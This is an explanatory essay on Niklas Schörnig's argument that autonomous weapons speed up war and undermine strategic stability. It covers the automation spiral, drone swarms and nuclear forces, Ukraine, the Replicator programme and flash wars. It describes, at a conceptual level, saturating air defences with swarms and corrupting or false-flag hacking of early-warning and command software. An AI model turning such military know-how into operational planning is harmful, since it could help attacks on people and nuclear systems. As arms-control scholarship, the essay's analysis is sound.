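# Niklas Schörnig on autonomous weapons, the speed of war and strategic stability

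## Schörnig's work and the case for putting security first

Niklas Schörnig is a political scientist and economist at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF) who works on drones, the military use of artificial intelligence (AI) and arms control. He argues that the gravest danger of automating weapons is that it speeds up war, which pushes rivals to arm and leaves people too little time to think in a crisis. This argument is his main contribution to the debate on autonomous weapons, and he made it most fully in a 2022 article with Christian Alwardt, another arms control researcher. Much of their reasoning about stability comes from earlier work by the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer.

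Schörnig earned his doctorate at Goethe University in Frankfurt and was a visiting professor there in 2011 and 2012. By 2022 he was a senior researcher at PRIF and headed its research group on emerging technology, order and stability. Berlin Science Week's *Niklas Schörnig* (2024) describes his field as military technologies and their consequences for security. He was still at PRIF on 11 June 2026, when he joined a public discussion in Frankfurt on AI and war, according to interface's *Neue Technologien, neue Realitäten der Sicherheit?* (2026).

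His early writing was about drones. In 2012 he and Sauer asked why armed drones appeal to democracies; one attraction is that they spare the lives of the side that flies them. In a 2014 essay he asked how much room automated warfare leaves for human decisions. Schörnig (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military*, gave a brief version of his later argument that diplomats were concentrating on "killer robots" while computers and networks were shortening the time for every kind of military decision. Schörnig (2019), in *Unmanned Systems*, discussed what military robotics means for arms control.

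In 2022 he and Thomas Reinhold edited a volume on AI and arms control for readers without a computing background. It covers weapons of mass destruction, drones and cyber weapons, among others. It presents AI as able both to make older arms control instruments useless and to improve verification, the means by which states check that others keep an agreement. His institute, PRIF, still holds this view of AI. PRIF Blog's *Emerging Technologies* (2026) draws on a workshop PRIF held in the summer of 2026 to look for peaceful uses of new technology in verification. Schörnig was also one of the sixteen people who wrote PRIF's report on AI and global security, Daase, Diehl and colleagues' *Neue Realitäten in der globalen Sicherheit durch KI* (2025).

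### What makes a weapon autonomous

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The definition depends only on these two critical functions, selecting and attacking. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, breaks an attack into steps: finding the target, fixing its position, tracking it, selecting it, engaging it and assessing the damage. Machines have long done some of this work. A drone that steers itself between satellite waypoints does part of the finding, but it is an autonomous weapon only if it also selects and engages targets with no person involved.

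By this definition, autonomous weapons have existed for decades. Phalanx, a gun that protects warships from incoming missiles, selects and fires at targets by preset criteria when the crew switches it to automatic mode. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over a battlefield for hours and attacks a radar station when it detects the right emissions. Alwardt and Schörnig use both to illustrate a grey area, because each fits the definition but neither was designed specifically to kill people, and Phalanx operates in the fairly controlled surroundings of the open sea. They treat automated weapons as forerunners of more fully autonomous ones and admit that they can rarely say exactly where a given system belongs.

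Some governments tried to keep Phalanx and similar systems out of the debate by calling them "automatic" rather than "autonomous". Sauer answers that engineers don't agree on where to draw the line between the two, and that what matters is whether the machine attacks missiles or people, since only attacks on people raise humanitarian concerns. By that standard, the grey area has become more troubling since Alwardt and Schörnig wrote. Niemeyer (2026), in *Die Drohne entscheidet selbst, wen sie tötet*, reported that a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainians near Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had determined its own course of action. If that account is right, software performed the critical functions in an attack on people, which is the case critics had always had in mind.

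### Two kinds of stability

The security argument is based on the Cold War idea of strategic stability, a condition in which rivals have little reason to strike first (crisis stability) or to engage in an arms race (arms race stability).

Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to attack first or to escalate when tension is high. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning satellite indicated that the United States had launched one nuclear missile and then several more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought this was an odd way to attack and did not fully trust the system, so he correctly reported a false alarm. The episode was dangerous because a government that expects to lose its missiles on the ground has a reason to fire them as soon as it receives a warning, even a false one.

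Arms race stability exists when states feel no pressure to build more or better weapons for fear that a rival might do so. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against nuclear missiles, because a shield on one side would have given the other a reason to build enough missiles to get through it. The treaty lasted until 2002.

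### Law, ethics and security

The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2018) divides objections to autonomous weapons into three kinds: doubts about whether the technology can comply with the law of war, arguments of principle about human judgement and dignity, and worries about global stability and the likelihood of war.

The legal objection has had the most attention. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain. Critics say software cannot do this, because who counts as a civilian depends on context that no programmer can specify in advance. The roboticist Ronald Arkin replied that a machine need only do as well as human soldiers, and American diplomats have adopted this argument. Alwardt and Schörnig point to a dilemma in the legal case for a ban. Additional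 Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already obliges its parties to review new weapons for legality. If no autonomous weapon can comply with the law, the reviews should stop them all and a new ban looks unnecessary. If some pass, the legal objection no longer applies to those weapons. This argument simplifies practice, since each state runs its own review and a treaty would at least bind them to a common answer. But it shows how much the legal case depends on guesses about future technology.

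The ethical objection is that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised this objection at the Human Rights Council in 2013. The security objection is that these weapons make arms races and accidental escalation between states more likely, and lower the threshold for going to war because a government risks fewer of its own soldiers.

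Alwardt and Schörnig call security the most important of the three and give three reasons. One is that the danger does not depend on how anyone defines autonomy. Schörnig notes that a German F124 frigate can track more than 1,000 airborne targets at once at ranges of up to 400 kilometres. If an officer decides whether to fire, the ship is not an autonomous weapon, but the officer still relies on a picture that software has assembled and that nobody could check by hand in the time available.

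The danger also does not depend on whether the weapon is lethal. A Harpy that destroys an unmanned radar station kills nobody, so the dignity objection does not apply. But a government that has just lost its radars in a crisis may still conclude that a larger attack is coming.

Their last reason is that insecurity affects every state, whatever its ethics or its interpretation of the law. A defence ministry that dismisses arguments about dignity and trusts its own lawyers may still want to avoid an accidental war.

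The reasoning is sound, but it does not solve the problem of definitions. A danger may exist whatever we call the machines, but a treaty has to define what it limits, and Alwardt and Schörnig list clear definitions among the classic features of arms control. They also acknowledge that anyone who argues from security has to take states' security interests seriously, including their interest in the weapons, and may have to settle for restrictions where campaigners want a ban.

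### The charge against the campaigners

Security was part of the campaign's case from the start. In 2009 Altmann, the roboticist Noel Sharkey and two philosophers founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, whose members worried mainly about international security and the law of war. Larger organisations then took up the cause. Human Rights Watch published a report in 2012, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, grew from 7 members to 165 by August 2020. Its leaders had in mind the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which campaigners had won by pointing to maimed civilians. According to Alwardt and Schörnig, they took the same approach, and security became a secondary concern.

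At first the formula worked again. States began to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms which cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The talks became formal in 2017 and then slowed. Rosert and Sauer (2020) reported in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* that in May 2020 only 30 states backed the campaign's call for a ban. Most were from the Global South, and Austria was the only EU member among them. The United States, Russia and India would not negotiate a ban. Alwardt and Schörnig credit the campaigners with putting the subject on the agenda, but they argue that legal and ethical arguments persuaded states that had little to give up and left the technological leaders unmoved, because nobody had seriously addressed what those leaders hoped to gain or stood to lose.

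They add that the leaders would have to learn the argument. Soviet and American officials had to learn ideas such as stability and mutual deterrence over years of the Cold War. Alwardt and Schörnig write that China and India never went through that learning process and that other governments have forgotten its lessons.

It is hard to dispute that security came second in the debate. Altmann and Sauer, who both belong to the Committee for Robot Arms Control, complained of this in 2017. It is much less clear that this is why the great powers stayed away. Sauer's simpler explanation is that they want the weapons. Armed forces had little need for a niche device like blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995 before any army had fielded them, but they expect autonomy to improve almost everything they own. Sauer also finds signs that Washington and Beijing already see the strategic risk. Chinese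 thinkers, for example, use the term "battlefield singularity" for the point at which combat becomes too fast for human minds to follow. If governments understand the danger and build the weapons anyway, explaining it to them better may not change much.

Campaigners show little sign of changing their basic position. In *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), Harvard Human Rights Clinic recommends new strategies for messages, partners and tactics but insists on preserving the movement's fundamental principles.

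### The case for dignity

Elvira Rosert, a scholar of international relations in Hamburg, and Sauer drew a different lesson from the same stalled campaign. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), they argue that human dignity is a better ground for a prohibition than the legal argument about civilians. They wrote before Alwardt and Schörnig and were not criticizing the security argument, but the proposals compete because each pair says a different argument should lead.

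Rosert and Sauer start from a weakness in the legal case. If the problem with autonomous weapons is that they cannot tell civilians from soldiers, better sensors and software may one day solve it. The legal case also implies that a machine may kill soldiers freely as long as it spares civilians, which Rosert and Sauer reject because soldiers have dignity too. Their objection, which no technical advance would answer, is that an algorithm that kills treats its victim as a data point. It cannot understand what taking a life means, so no one recognises the victim as a human being at the moment of death.

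Rosert and Sauer reject the objection that the dead are equally dead whoever kills them. They argue that the difference matters to the person dying and even more to the society that does the killing, because a country in which no soldier has to live with having killed escapes a moral burden of war that it ought to bear. They also reject the complaint that nobody can define dignity, since lawyers work every day with "civilian" and "proportionality", which are no easier to define. Sauer cites as a precedent a 2006 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court, which struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not use the passengers as mere instruments, even to save people on the ground.

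On tactics, Alwardt and Schörnig concede that people grasp ethical arguments more readily than arguments about stability. Surveys published by the campaign support this. Worldwide opposition to autonomous weapons rose from 56 per cent in 2016 to 61 per cent in 2018, and respondents gave moral reasons more often than fear of escalation.

Alwardt and Schörnig are not convinced by the dignity argument. They point out that landmines and booby traps also kill without anyone deciding on the particular death, yet critics have rarely attacked them as an affront to dignity. If some human involvement preserves dignity, somebody has to say how much. That question bears on meaningful human control, the proposed rule that a person must understand and be able to direct each use of force, which Rosert and Sauer want states to write into law. Alwardt and Schörnig would rather make slowing military action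 the main aim and let human control follow from it.

Polls found majorities against these weapons in the United States (52 per cent), China (59 per cent) and Russia (60 per cent), but none of the three governments gave way. The record so far favours Alwardt and Schörnig's account of what moves great powers, though not yet their proposed remedy.

As reasons to prohibit autonomous weapons, though, dignity and security each cover cases that the other misses, so neither argument can replace the other. A government that uses autonomous drones against rebels on its own territory need not threaten a rival or start an arms race, but the objection from dignity still applies in full. A country may fear for its deterrent when another country's unmanned vessels shadow its nuclear-armed submarines, even if the vessels never fire at anyone and dignity is not at stake.

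Alwardt and Schörnig disagree with Rosert and Sauer less than their titles and slogans suggest. Both pairs want binding limits on autonomous weapons and think the campaign copied its predecessors too closely. Alwardt and Schörnig repeat Rosert and Sauer's judgement that its strategy was "less than optimal". Both pairs also think the argument about civilians could be challenged if the technology improves enough, though Rosert and Sauer think so large an improvement is unlikely. Rosert and Sauer also say they favour using "whatever valid argument there is". Sauer does this in his 2021 article, where he sets out the strategic risks before discussing dignity and tells the great powers that restraint is in their own interest.

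## Why armed forces automate and why their rivals follow

Alwardt and Schörnig begin with what armed forces hope to gain from automation.

The oldest attraction of uncrewed weapons, which Schörnig and Sauer had noted in armed drones, is that they put no crew at risk. An uncrewed machine also needs no room for a pilot, so it can stay out longer and carry more weapons than a crewed machine of the same size. Remote control is enough for both advantages, but it depends on a radio link. Commands sent by satellite can arrive several seconds late, which matters little over a country without air defences but a great deal in a fight with another aircraft. An enemy can jam the signal, and the drone's own transmissions may reveal its position. No reliable long-distance link exists under water.

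A weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself can operate without a link to a human operator. Alwardt and Schörnig report the hope that this will make such weapons impossible to hack, but they also warn that automated systems may still be open to jamming and hacking. Removing the link prevents attacks through it, but an enemy can still jam satellite navigation or try to fool the sensors.

Speed is another reason to automate. Once software handles most of a task, the person who has to approve each step is the slowest part of the system. A warship's crew cannot rank incoming missiles by urgency and fire at each one by hand in the time available, and Alwardt and Schörnig expect the same reasoning to spread from ship defence to other kinds of combat.

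Alwardt and Schörnig's best-known example comes from air combat. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged a simulated dogfight between an AI and a US Air Force pilot, and the AI won 5–0. Many observers had expected it to win, but not so clearly. Reports of a similar Chinese experiment with the same result followed in 2021. Alwardt and Schörnig cautioned that the simulated airspace was highly controlled and that moving to real missions would be a significant leap.

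Militaries have since taken part of that leap. In *Technical, Military, and Political Developments in the Field of Drones* (2024), a chapter in PRIF's yearly CNTR Monitor, Schörnig reports that DARPA staged a mock dogfight in September 2023 between real jets, some flown by AI and some by people. DARPA would not say who won. In a similar Chinese test a few months earlier, the human pilot had no chance. Software can therefore fly a jet in a duel, but there it faces only one opponent and does not have to work out who the enemy is.

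Armed forces also have reasons not to automate. No commander wants to lose control of his own units, and a faulty weapon could kill soldiers on its own side faster than anyone could intervene. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) quotes Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, who said in 2016 that the United States would not let machines take lethal decisions. Work added that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to decide how to compete.

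### The automation spiral

Alwardt and Schörnig call the result of such reasoning an "automation spiral". One state automates so that it can act faster. Its rival now has less time to respond and fears defeat, so it automates too. The first state loses its lead and looks for more speed. At the centre of the spiral is an acceleration loop in which time pressure leads to automation, which adds to the time pressure.

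Alwardt and Schörnig conclude that a rumour that one side is ahead can be enough to start an arms race. Satellites and inspectors can count tanks, but the quality of an autonomous weapon lies mostly in its software, and a drone that needs a pilot may look exactly like one that does not. Networks make a rival's strength even harder to judge, because the same drones are much more effective when they share data well.

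The table below shows the problem with illustrative numbers that are not Schörnig's. States A and B each choose whether to hold back or automate. Each cell gives the outcome's value to A, then to B, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | B holds back | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by automating and 3 by holding back. If B automates, A gets 2 by automating and 1 by holding back. A therefore automates regardless of what B does. B reasons in the same way, so both end up with 2, although both could have had 3 by holding back.

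Rumours make no difference in this game, because A automates whatever it believes about B. They do matter if governments also fear the weapons themselves. Suppose A decides that automating alone is worth only 3, because the weapons might start a war by accident, and that mutual restraint is worth 4. A now prefers to hold back if B does. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B automating in secret. Holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or 4 − 3*p*. Automating is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Holding back is therefore better only while *p* is below one half. If falling behind would be a disaster, worth −6 instead of 1, A automates once *p* exceeds one ninth, or about 11 per cent.

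Alwardt and Schörnig's plan to teach governments about stability is in effect an attempt to move them from the first game to the second. If it worked, the great powers would want restraint but would still need a way to check on each other, which is difficult because software is hard to verify.

Real governments have more choices than the table allows. They deal with each other repeatedly, so they can reward restraint and punish cheating. A state that falls behind may also turn to cyber attacks or rely more heavily on nuclear weapons instead of copying its rival, as Alwardt and Schörnig point out. That would end the race in autonomous weapons, but it would not make anyone safer.

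### Swarms

A swarm consists of many uncrewed systems that coordinate and act as one force. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 Perdix micro-drones, which fighter jets can release in flight. Altmann and Sauer expect swarms to be cheap, expendable and very hard to stop.

Drone attacks are hard to defend against mostly because an air defence battery can engage only so many targets at once and has only so many missiles. If enough drones arrive together from several directions, some get through. The defender may also run out of money, since a single Patriot missile costs more than five million dollars and the drones cost far less.

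None of this takes much AI. The Iranian Shahed drones that Russia fires at Ukraine fly to fixed coordinates by satellite navigation. At light shows, one central computer usually controls all the drones, and the record was 5,293 drones when Schörnig wrote his chapter. He concludes that a swarm with modest software could push even a powerful state's defences to their limit. Better AI matters when the defender jams the signals, because the drones then have to navigate and divide up the targets on their own.

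Well-equipped defenders have so far done better than this suggests. In April 2024 Iran attacked Israel with more than 170 drones, 120 ballistic missiles and 30 cruise missiles, and Israel's armed forces said they had stopped 99 per cent. According to ITWeb, the United Arab Emirates said it had intercepted 121 of the 129 drones it detected in a single day, or 94 per cent. At that rate, about 60 out of 1,000 drones would get through, and probably more as the defenders used up their missiles. Large countries with few defences are worse off. When Schörnig wrote, Ukraine had three Patriot systems and needed at least seven.

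The most alarming use of a swarm would be an attack on nuclear forces. Alwardt and Schörnig mention it in half a sentence, drawing on a more detailed account by Altmann and Sauer. A small drone carries only a few hundred grams of explosive, too little to break open a missile silo, but a swarm could damage exposed parts that nuclear forces depend on, such as antennas, sensors and air intakes. Autonomous vessels could also hunt for submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Altmann and Sauer admit that an attacker might have little confidence of disarming its enemy this way, but they argue that the mere possibility would make nuclear powers more nervous and less trusting.

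Ukraine carried out a partial version of this attack in June 2025, when drones launched from lorries deep inside Russia damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. People steered the drones remotely, so this was not an autonomous swarm, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But the attack showed that small, cheap drones can reach part of a nuclear arsenal.

### How the technology spreads

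Nuclear weapons require uranium or plutonium and large plants to process it, which other states can watch and try to block. Autonomous weapons do not require such rare materials. Altmann and Sauer give the example of lidar, a laser sensor used in self-driving cars, whose price had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars by 2017. Software is even easier to pass on, because anyone who steals it has a perfect copy. Altmann and Sauer thought it was already possible in 2017 to make a remotely controlled drone fire whenever a simple program recognised a certain pattern. A professional army would not trust such a weapon, but a government or armed group that cared little about whom the weapon hit might.

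Drones have spread quickly. By Schörnig's count, one country had used armed drones by 2001, four by 2015 and twenty by 2023. Almost any university aviation department can now build small drones from parts anyone can buy, and 3D printers make it easier. The Islamic State dropped grenades from small drones in Iraq in the 2010s. *Minding the Drone Gap* (Andersson and Simon, 2024) reports that drones were used in the civil wars in Sudan, Syria and Myanmar. International export controls do little to stop the spread, since the strictest rules apply only to drones that can carry more than 500 kilograms over more than 300 kilometres. In 2020 the United States stopped applying those rules to drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour.

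Alwardt and Schörnig argue that the spread of these weapons gives the leading states a reason to accept limits. They expect others to catch up with the United States and China, and the weapons will then threaten the states that invented them. This argument is stronger for crude weapons than for advanced ones, because a militia can copy a program that recognises the outline of a tank, but even the Pentagon has found it difficult to get thousands of machines to work together reliably.

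### Ukraine, Replicator and China

The war in Ukraine mostly supports the claim that combat pushes armies towards autonomy, though the main pressure there has been jamming rather than speed. Pilots steer most small drones by radio, so both sides jam the radio. Schörnig wrote in 2024 that jamming creates pressure to automate the drones, and that automated drones create pressure to automate the defences against them. This is the same spiral that time pressure causes.

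AI World (2026) cites a field study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in which the share of drones that reached their targets rose with AI guidance from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. Ukraine wanted half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have such guidance, up from less than 0.5 per cent. Software steers these drones over the last 100 to 1,000 metres, but they are not LAWS because a person still chooses the target, which is one of the two critical functions. Russia's V2U loitering munitions go further and identify targets without an operator, according to Vision of Humanity, which publishes the Global Peace Index. They run on a chip from the American company Nvidia, which shows that exporters can do little to keep a civilian product out of weapons once it is good enough to be used in them.

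Two countries at war will copy each other's weapons whichever theory of arms races is correct. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) therefore separates the claim that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI from the claim that this drives the great powers to race, and notes that the two claims are not equally well supported. The war in Ukraine has cut development times from years to months, which is good evidence that fighting speeds up development. Evidence of a race between great powers has to come from what the United States and China do in peacetime.

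In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025 for a possible war with China. It was a direct response to a rival, as the automation spiral predicts, but the results were poor. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites a former defence official who said that only hundreds had reached the forces by the summer of 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that a former director of the programme also put the number in the hundreds, with "thousands more on contract". A Wall Street Journal report, relayed by WJBC, described software failures, unreliable hardware and production delays.

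A state that wants to race may thus be unable to. Such difficulties slow the arms race and give diplomats time that Alwardt and Schörnig did not count on, but they do little to reassure a rival. The Washington Times (2025) noted that the exact number of drones fielded is classified, so a planner in Beijing has to guess it and will probably not guess low.

The failure did not make Washington more cautious either. It moved the programme to Special Operations Command and turned to larger attack drones with longer range, as Breaking Defense's *'It's alive'* (2025) reported. Replicator's budget was about $1 billion over two years, whereas the Pentagon has requested $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them for 2027 alone. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants roughly $50 billion more for autonomous and robotic systems. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production,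 Hegseth says*, quotes his forecast of "hundreds of thousands" of one-way attack systems this year and millions in later years. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin work by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo described in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

This military build-up is very large, but speed is not the main argument for it. Hegseth argues that cheap drones can beat expensive weapons, and the memo tasks the new command with "winning the cost exchange". Of the $53.6 billion, only $4.5 billion is for "collaborative autonomy", while $14.4 billion is for stopping other people's drones. The number of drones may still lead to autonomy, because no army can train a pilot for each of a million drones. Vision of Humanity mentions one demonstration in which a single operator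 controlled more than 200.

China is working on many of the same things. Besides its AI dogfights, Schörnig's chapter describes a Chinese ship, then under construction, that was the first designed specifically as an aircraft carrier for drones. It is about a third of the size of an ordinary carrier and seems too small for crewed aircraft. The ship does not fit well with the claim that each side simply reacts to the other, since the United States had no such vessel to copy. China may have built it for its own reasons, such as to gain reach at sea without paying for a full carrier. American officials openly name China as the reason for their programmes, so there is much better evidence that the United States is reacting to China than that China is reacting to the United States.

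### An arms race or an innovation race?

Stefka Schmid, Daniel Lambach, Carlo Diehl and Christian Reuter think the image of an AI arms race is misleading. In *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (2025), they propose the term "geopolitical innovation race" instead, based on a study of 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union.

They find that competition over AI differs from an arms race in four ways. One side's gain need not be the other's loss, because common standards and shared research can benefit both. The competitors are networks of companies, universities and ministries rather than states acting as single units. Governments want growth and prestige as well as security. Finally, the strategy papers of all three powers mostly describe AI as a key technology for the whole economy and seldom as a weapon, though Chinese documents occasionally mention things like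 "killer bees".

Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) also argue in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* that the arms race metaphor does harm, because it encourages governments to put speed before safety and leaves little hope of controlling autonomous weapons. This is a problem for Schörnig, who wants the prospect of a race to frighten governments into restraint, since a defence minister who hears that a race has begun may well decide to try to win it.

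This is only a partial objection to the automation spiral, though, because the 34 papers are about AI in general, while Alwardt and Schörnig are writing about weapons. Two countries can both gain from better medical software, but a swarm that can destroy a neighbour's radars makes the neighbour less safe. Schmid and colleagues also accept that an innovation race can produce the same losses as an arms race. *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* (2025) takes a position in between, arguing that there is no single AI arms race but several overlapping contests, in areas such as air warfare and nuclear deterrence, which AI makes more intense. This view fits the evidence from Ukraine and Washington better than the idea of a single race or a mostly economic one.

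If the innovation race is real, it also makes restraint harder. In an ordinary arms race, a state can stop by not buying the weapon. But a state that improves its sensors, chips and software for civilian reasons also moves closer to autonomous weapons, even if its military has not asked for them, and its rivals can see this. Chatham House (2026) finds that international tension and the military uses of AI are already pushing more countries to develop their own AI. Even when these countries honestly describe this as investment in their economies, their neighbours have reason to prepare for the weapons it could produce.

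## How faster decisions can turn a crisis into a war

Schörnig had already described the acceleration loop in his 2018 paper, with data as a second source of pressure. Officers have less time for each decision and more sensor data to consider, so they hand more of the work to computers, and the pace rises again. He argues that each repetition leaves them less chance to examine a crisis critically while they are in it.

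This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the loop. Suppose an attack takes 120 seconds to arrive. The defender needs 20 seconds to detect it, 60 for people to assess it and 30 to give the order to respond, which leaves 10 seconds to spare. The rival then buys faster missiles, which arrive in 80 seconds. Detection and the order still take 50 seconds, so at most 30 remain for the assessment, half of what people need. The defender can accept a hastier human assessment or leave it to software that takes, say, 2 seconds.

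With the software, the defender can respond after 52 seconds instead of 110. But the rival now faces a counter-attack that may start 58 seconds earlier, so it has a reason to automate its own assessment. If arrival times later fall below 52 seconds, the person who gives the order becomes the main source of delay, and the argument for automating the assessment applies to the order too.

The time available to respond depends on the weapons involved. Altmann and Sauer give several hours for bombers and cruise missiles and 10 to 30 minutes for ballistic missiles, but two swarms at close range might have a fraction of a second. The pressure to automate is therefore much stronger in some kinds of fighting than in others.

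### How a war could start by mistake

Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, calls escalation inadvertent when a state does something it considers harmless but its rival sees as crossing a line, and accidental when it results from a mistake or an unauthorised act. Schörnig, writing alone and with Alwardt, describes four ways such escalation could lead to war.

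One danger is that officers may put too much trust in a computer-made picture of the situation that nobody has time to check. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, examines this kind of decision-support software. Some programs describe a situation, while others predict what will happen next or recommend a response. Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that even a program that only describes can push a commander towards escalation through the way it presents the information. They trust predictions about intentions least. Software can calculate where a missile will land, but any output about what a rival government wants is a guess.

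People also tend to accept a machine's output, which psychologists call automation bias. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who gave some participants a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task. Those participants did worse than people who had no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Horowitz also mentions the American Patriot missile crews who fired on their own side in 2003 because they were too confident that the system could tell friend from foe.

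A crisis can also turn into a war because a government misreads its rival's machines. Outsiders find it hard to predict what a highly automated weapon will do, and when it does something alarming, they cannot easily tell whether it was following orders or malfunctioning. The confusion is most dangerous where nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. The United States uses the same satellites to warn of nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. If a rival hacked those satellites to gain an advantage in a conventional war, Washington might think a nuclear strike was coming. Johnson argues that time pressure makes such misunderstandings escalate faster and leaves fewer chances to calm things down, because each side has to react before it knows what the other meant.

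Hackers could also cause the mistake deliberately. Schörnig points out that attackers have broken into systems experts once considered secure. According to SIPRI, an intruder might corrupt a program so that it misjudges a threat, or shut it down just when commanders depend on it. Johnson describes a third party that attacks a state's nuclear command system under a false flag, so that the victim blames its rival and prepares for war. Tracing such an attack usually takes far longer than a government would have in a fast crisis.

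Finally, software may fail only under extreme conditions, which are hard to test for in peacetime. Horowitz notes that developers training a program to recognise a nuclear attack have no set of real attacks to train it on, so they have to simulate them. Altmann and Sauer add that rival forces cannot rehearse a battle together to see how their programs will interact. During the Cold War, sunlight reflected off clouds and a training tape loaded by accident both caused false warnings of nuclear attack. People found the errors because they had enough time to check.

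Software that only prepares the information officers see, as on the German F124 frigate, is enough for any of these routes, even if no weapon fires by itself. Stanislav Petrov could doubt his satellite warning in 1983 because he had a few minutes and some idea of how a real attack would look. An officer with 30 seconds and a screen full of processed data may still give the order, but has much less basis for refusing. SIPRI similarly concludes that decision-support software raises the nuclear risk more by taking away the conditions in which people can exercise judgement than by removing people.

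### Flash wars

Altmann and Sauer also describe how fighting could begin without anyone deciding to start it. In their scenario, two rivals have swarms close to each other during a severe crisis. One side's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket. It has a split second to react and may lose the swarm if it waits, so it attacks. The other side's software detects a real attack and strikes back. By the time anyone at headquarters understands what has happened, the two swarms are at war. The American defence analyst Paul Scharre calls this a "flash war".

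The name alludes to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices in New York collapsed and high-speed trading programs played an essential part. Altmann and Sauer use the crash as evidence that algorithms can trigger each other in ways nobody intended. They also cite a case from 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon up to $23.7 million.

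This can happen even if neither program is faulty. Suppose one program always sets its price 1 per cent below its competitor's, and the competitor always sets its price 30 per cent above the first program's. Each round then multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.3, or about 1.29, so the price more than doubles every three rounds. Two weapon systems would escalate in the same way if each responded to an attack with a slightly larger one.

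Schörnig's 2018 paper cites Scharre as well as Altmann and Sauer on the speed of war, but it does not make the comparison with the stock market. The comparison is useful mainly because "circuit breakers", rules that suspend trading when prices move too fast, stopped the crash. Altmann and Sauer point out that no authority above states could suspend a battle in the same way. Regulators also get a lot of practice because small crashes happen all the time, while armed forces would have to get their safeguards right without that practice.

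In other respects, weapons are less prone to runaway reactions than trading programs. They take time to reach their targets and they run out, which may give people a chance to intervene after the first exchange. A flash war also requires both sides to have allowed their software to open fire, and Altmann and Sauer accept that one could not start this way against an enemy without such weapons. A sudden battle between machines is therefore easier to imagine than a war between them. The greater danger probably comes in the hours after such a battle, when ships have sunk and neither government can prove that its software made a mistake.

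### Why AI may not make war more likely

Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. He thinks much of the literature makes "strong negative assumptions" about how states will handle uncertainty. With different assumptions, in his view, one can plausibly argue that AI will not raise the risk of nuclear war.

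Horowitz questions why any armed force would let software run its early-warning systems, as writers on the subject fear. Militaries want their equipment to work and test it thoroughly, and they are most reluctant to give up control of weapons of mass destruction. The difficulty of testing AI is already a major obstacle to its use in the American forces. Political leaders want to decide for themselves whether a conflict escalates, so they also have a reason to reject a machine that could make that decision for them. In 2022 the United States declared that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should stay in control of such weapons.

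Horowitz also argues that speed can help. Software that recognises a missile launch sooner gives leaders more time to consider their response. In the example above, if detection took 5 seconds instead of 20, people would have 45 seconds for the assessment instead of 30. Tired, angry or badly trained people make deadly mistakes too, and good software might prevent some of those mistakes. Too little trust in software can also be dangerous, because officers might ignore a program that had correctly identified a false alarm. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and to judge it about right once they have enough experience.

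He is equally sceptical that AI will let a state find and destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons. To destroy mobile missile launchers, an attacker would have to track all of them at once across a large country and hit them before they moved. Hunting submarines would take huge numbers of quiet underwater drones and sensors, with better batteries than exist today. An attacker who missed even a few weapons could expect retaliation.

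This is a strong reply to the idea that governments will casually automate a nuclear launch, but a weaker one to Schörnig, who worries about the pace of war as a whole. Armed forces have already automated the defence of warships to make it faster. Faster detection does not end the acceleration loop either. Even if detection were instant, the defender in the example would have 50 seconds for an assessment that takes 60, and the rival could shorten the arrival time again.

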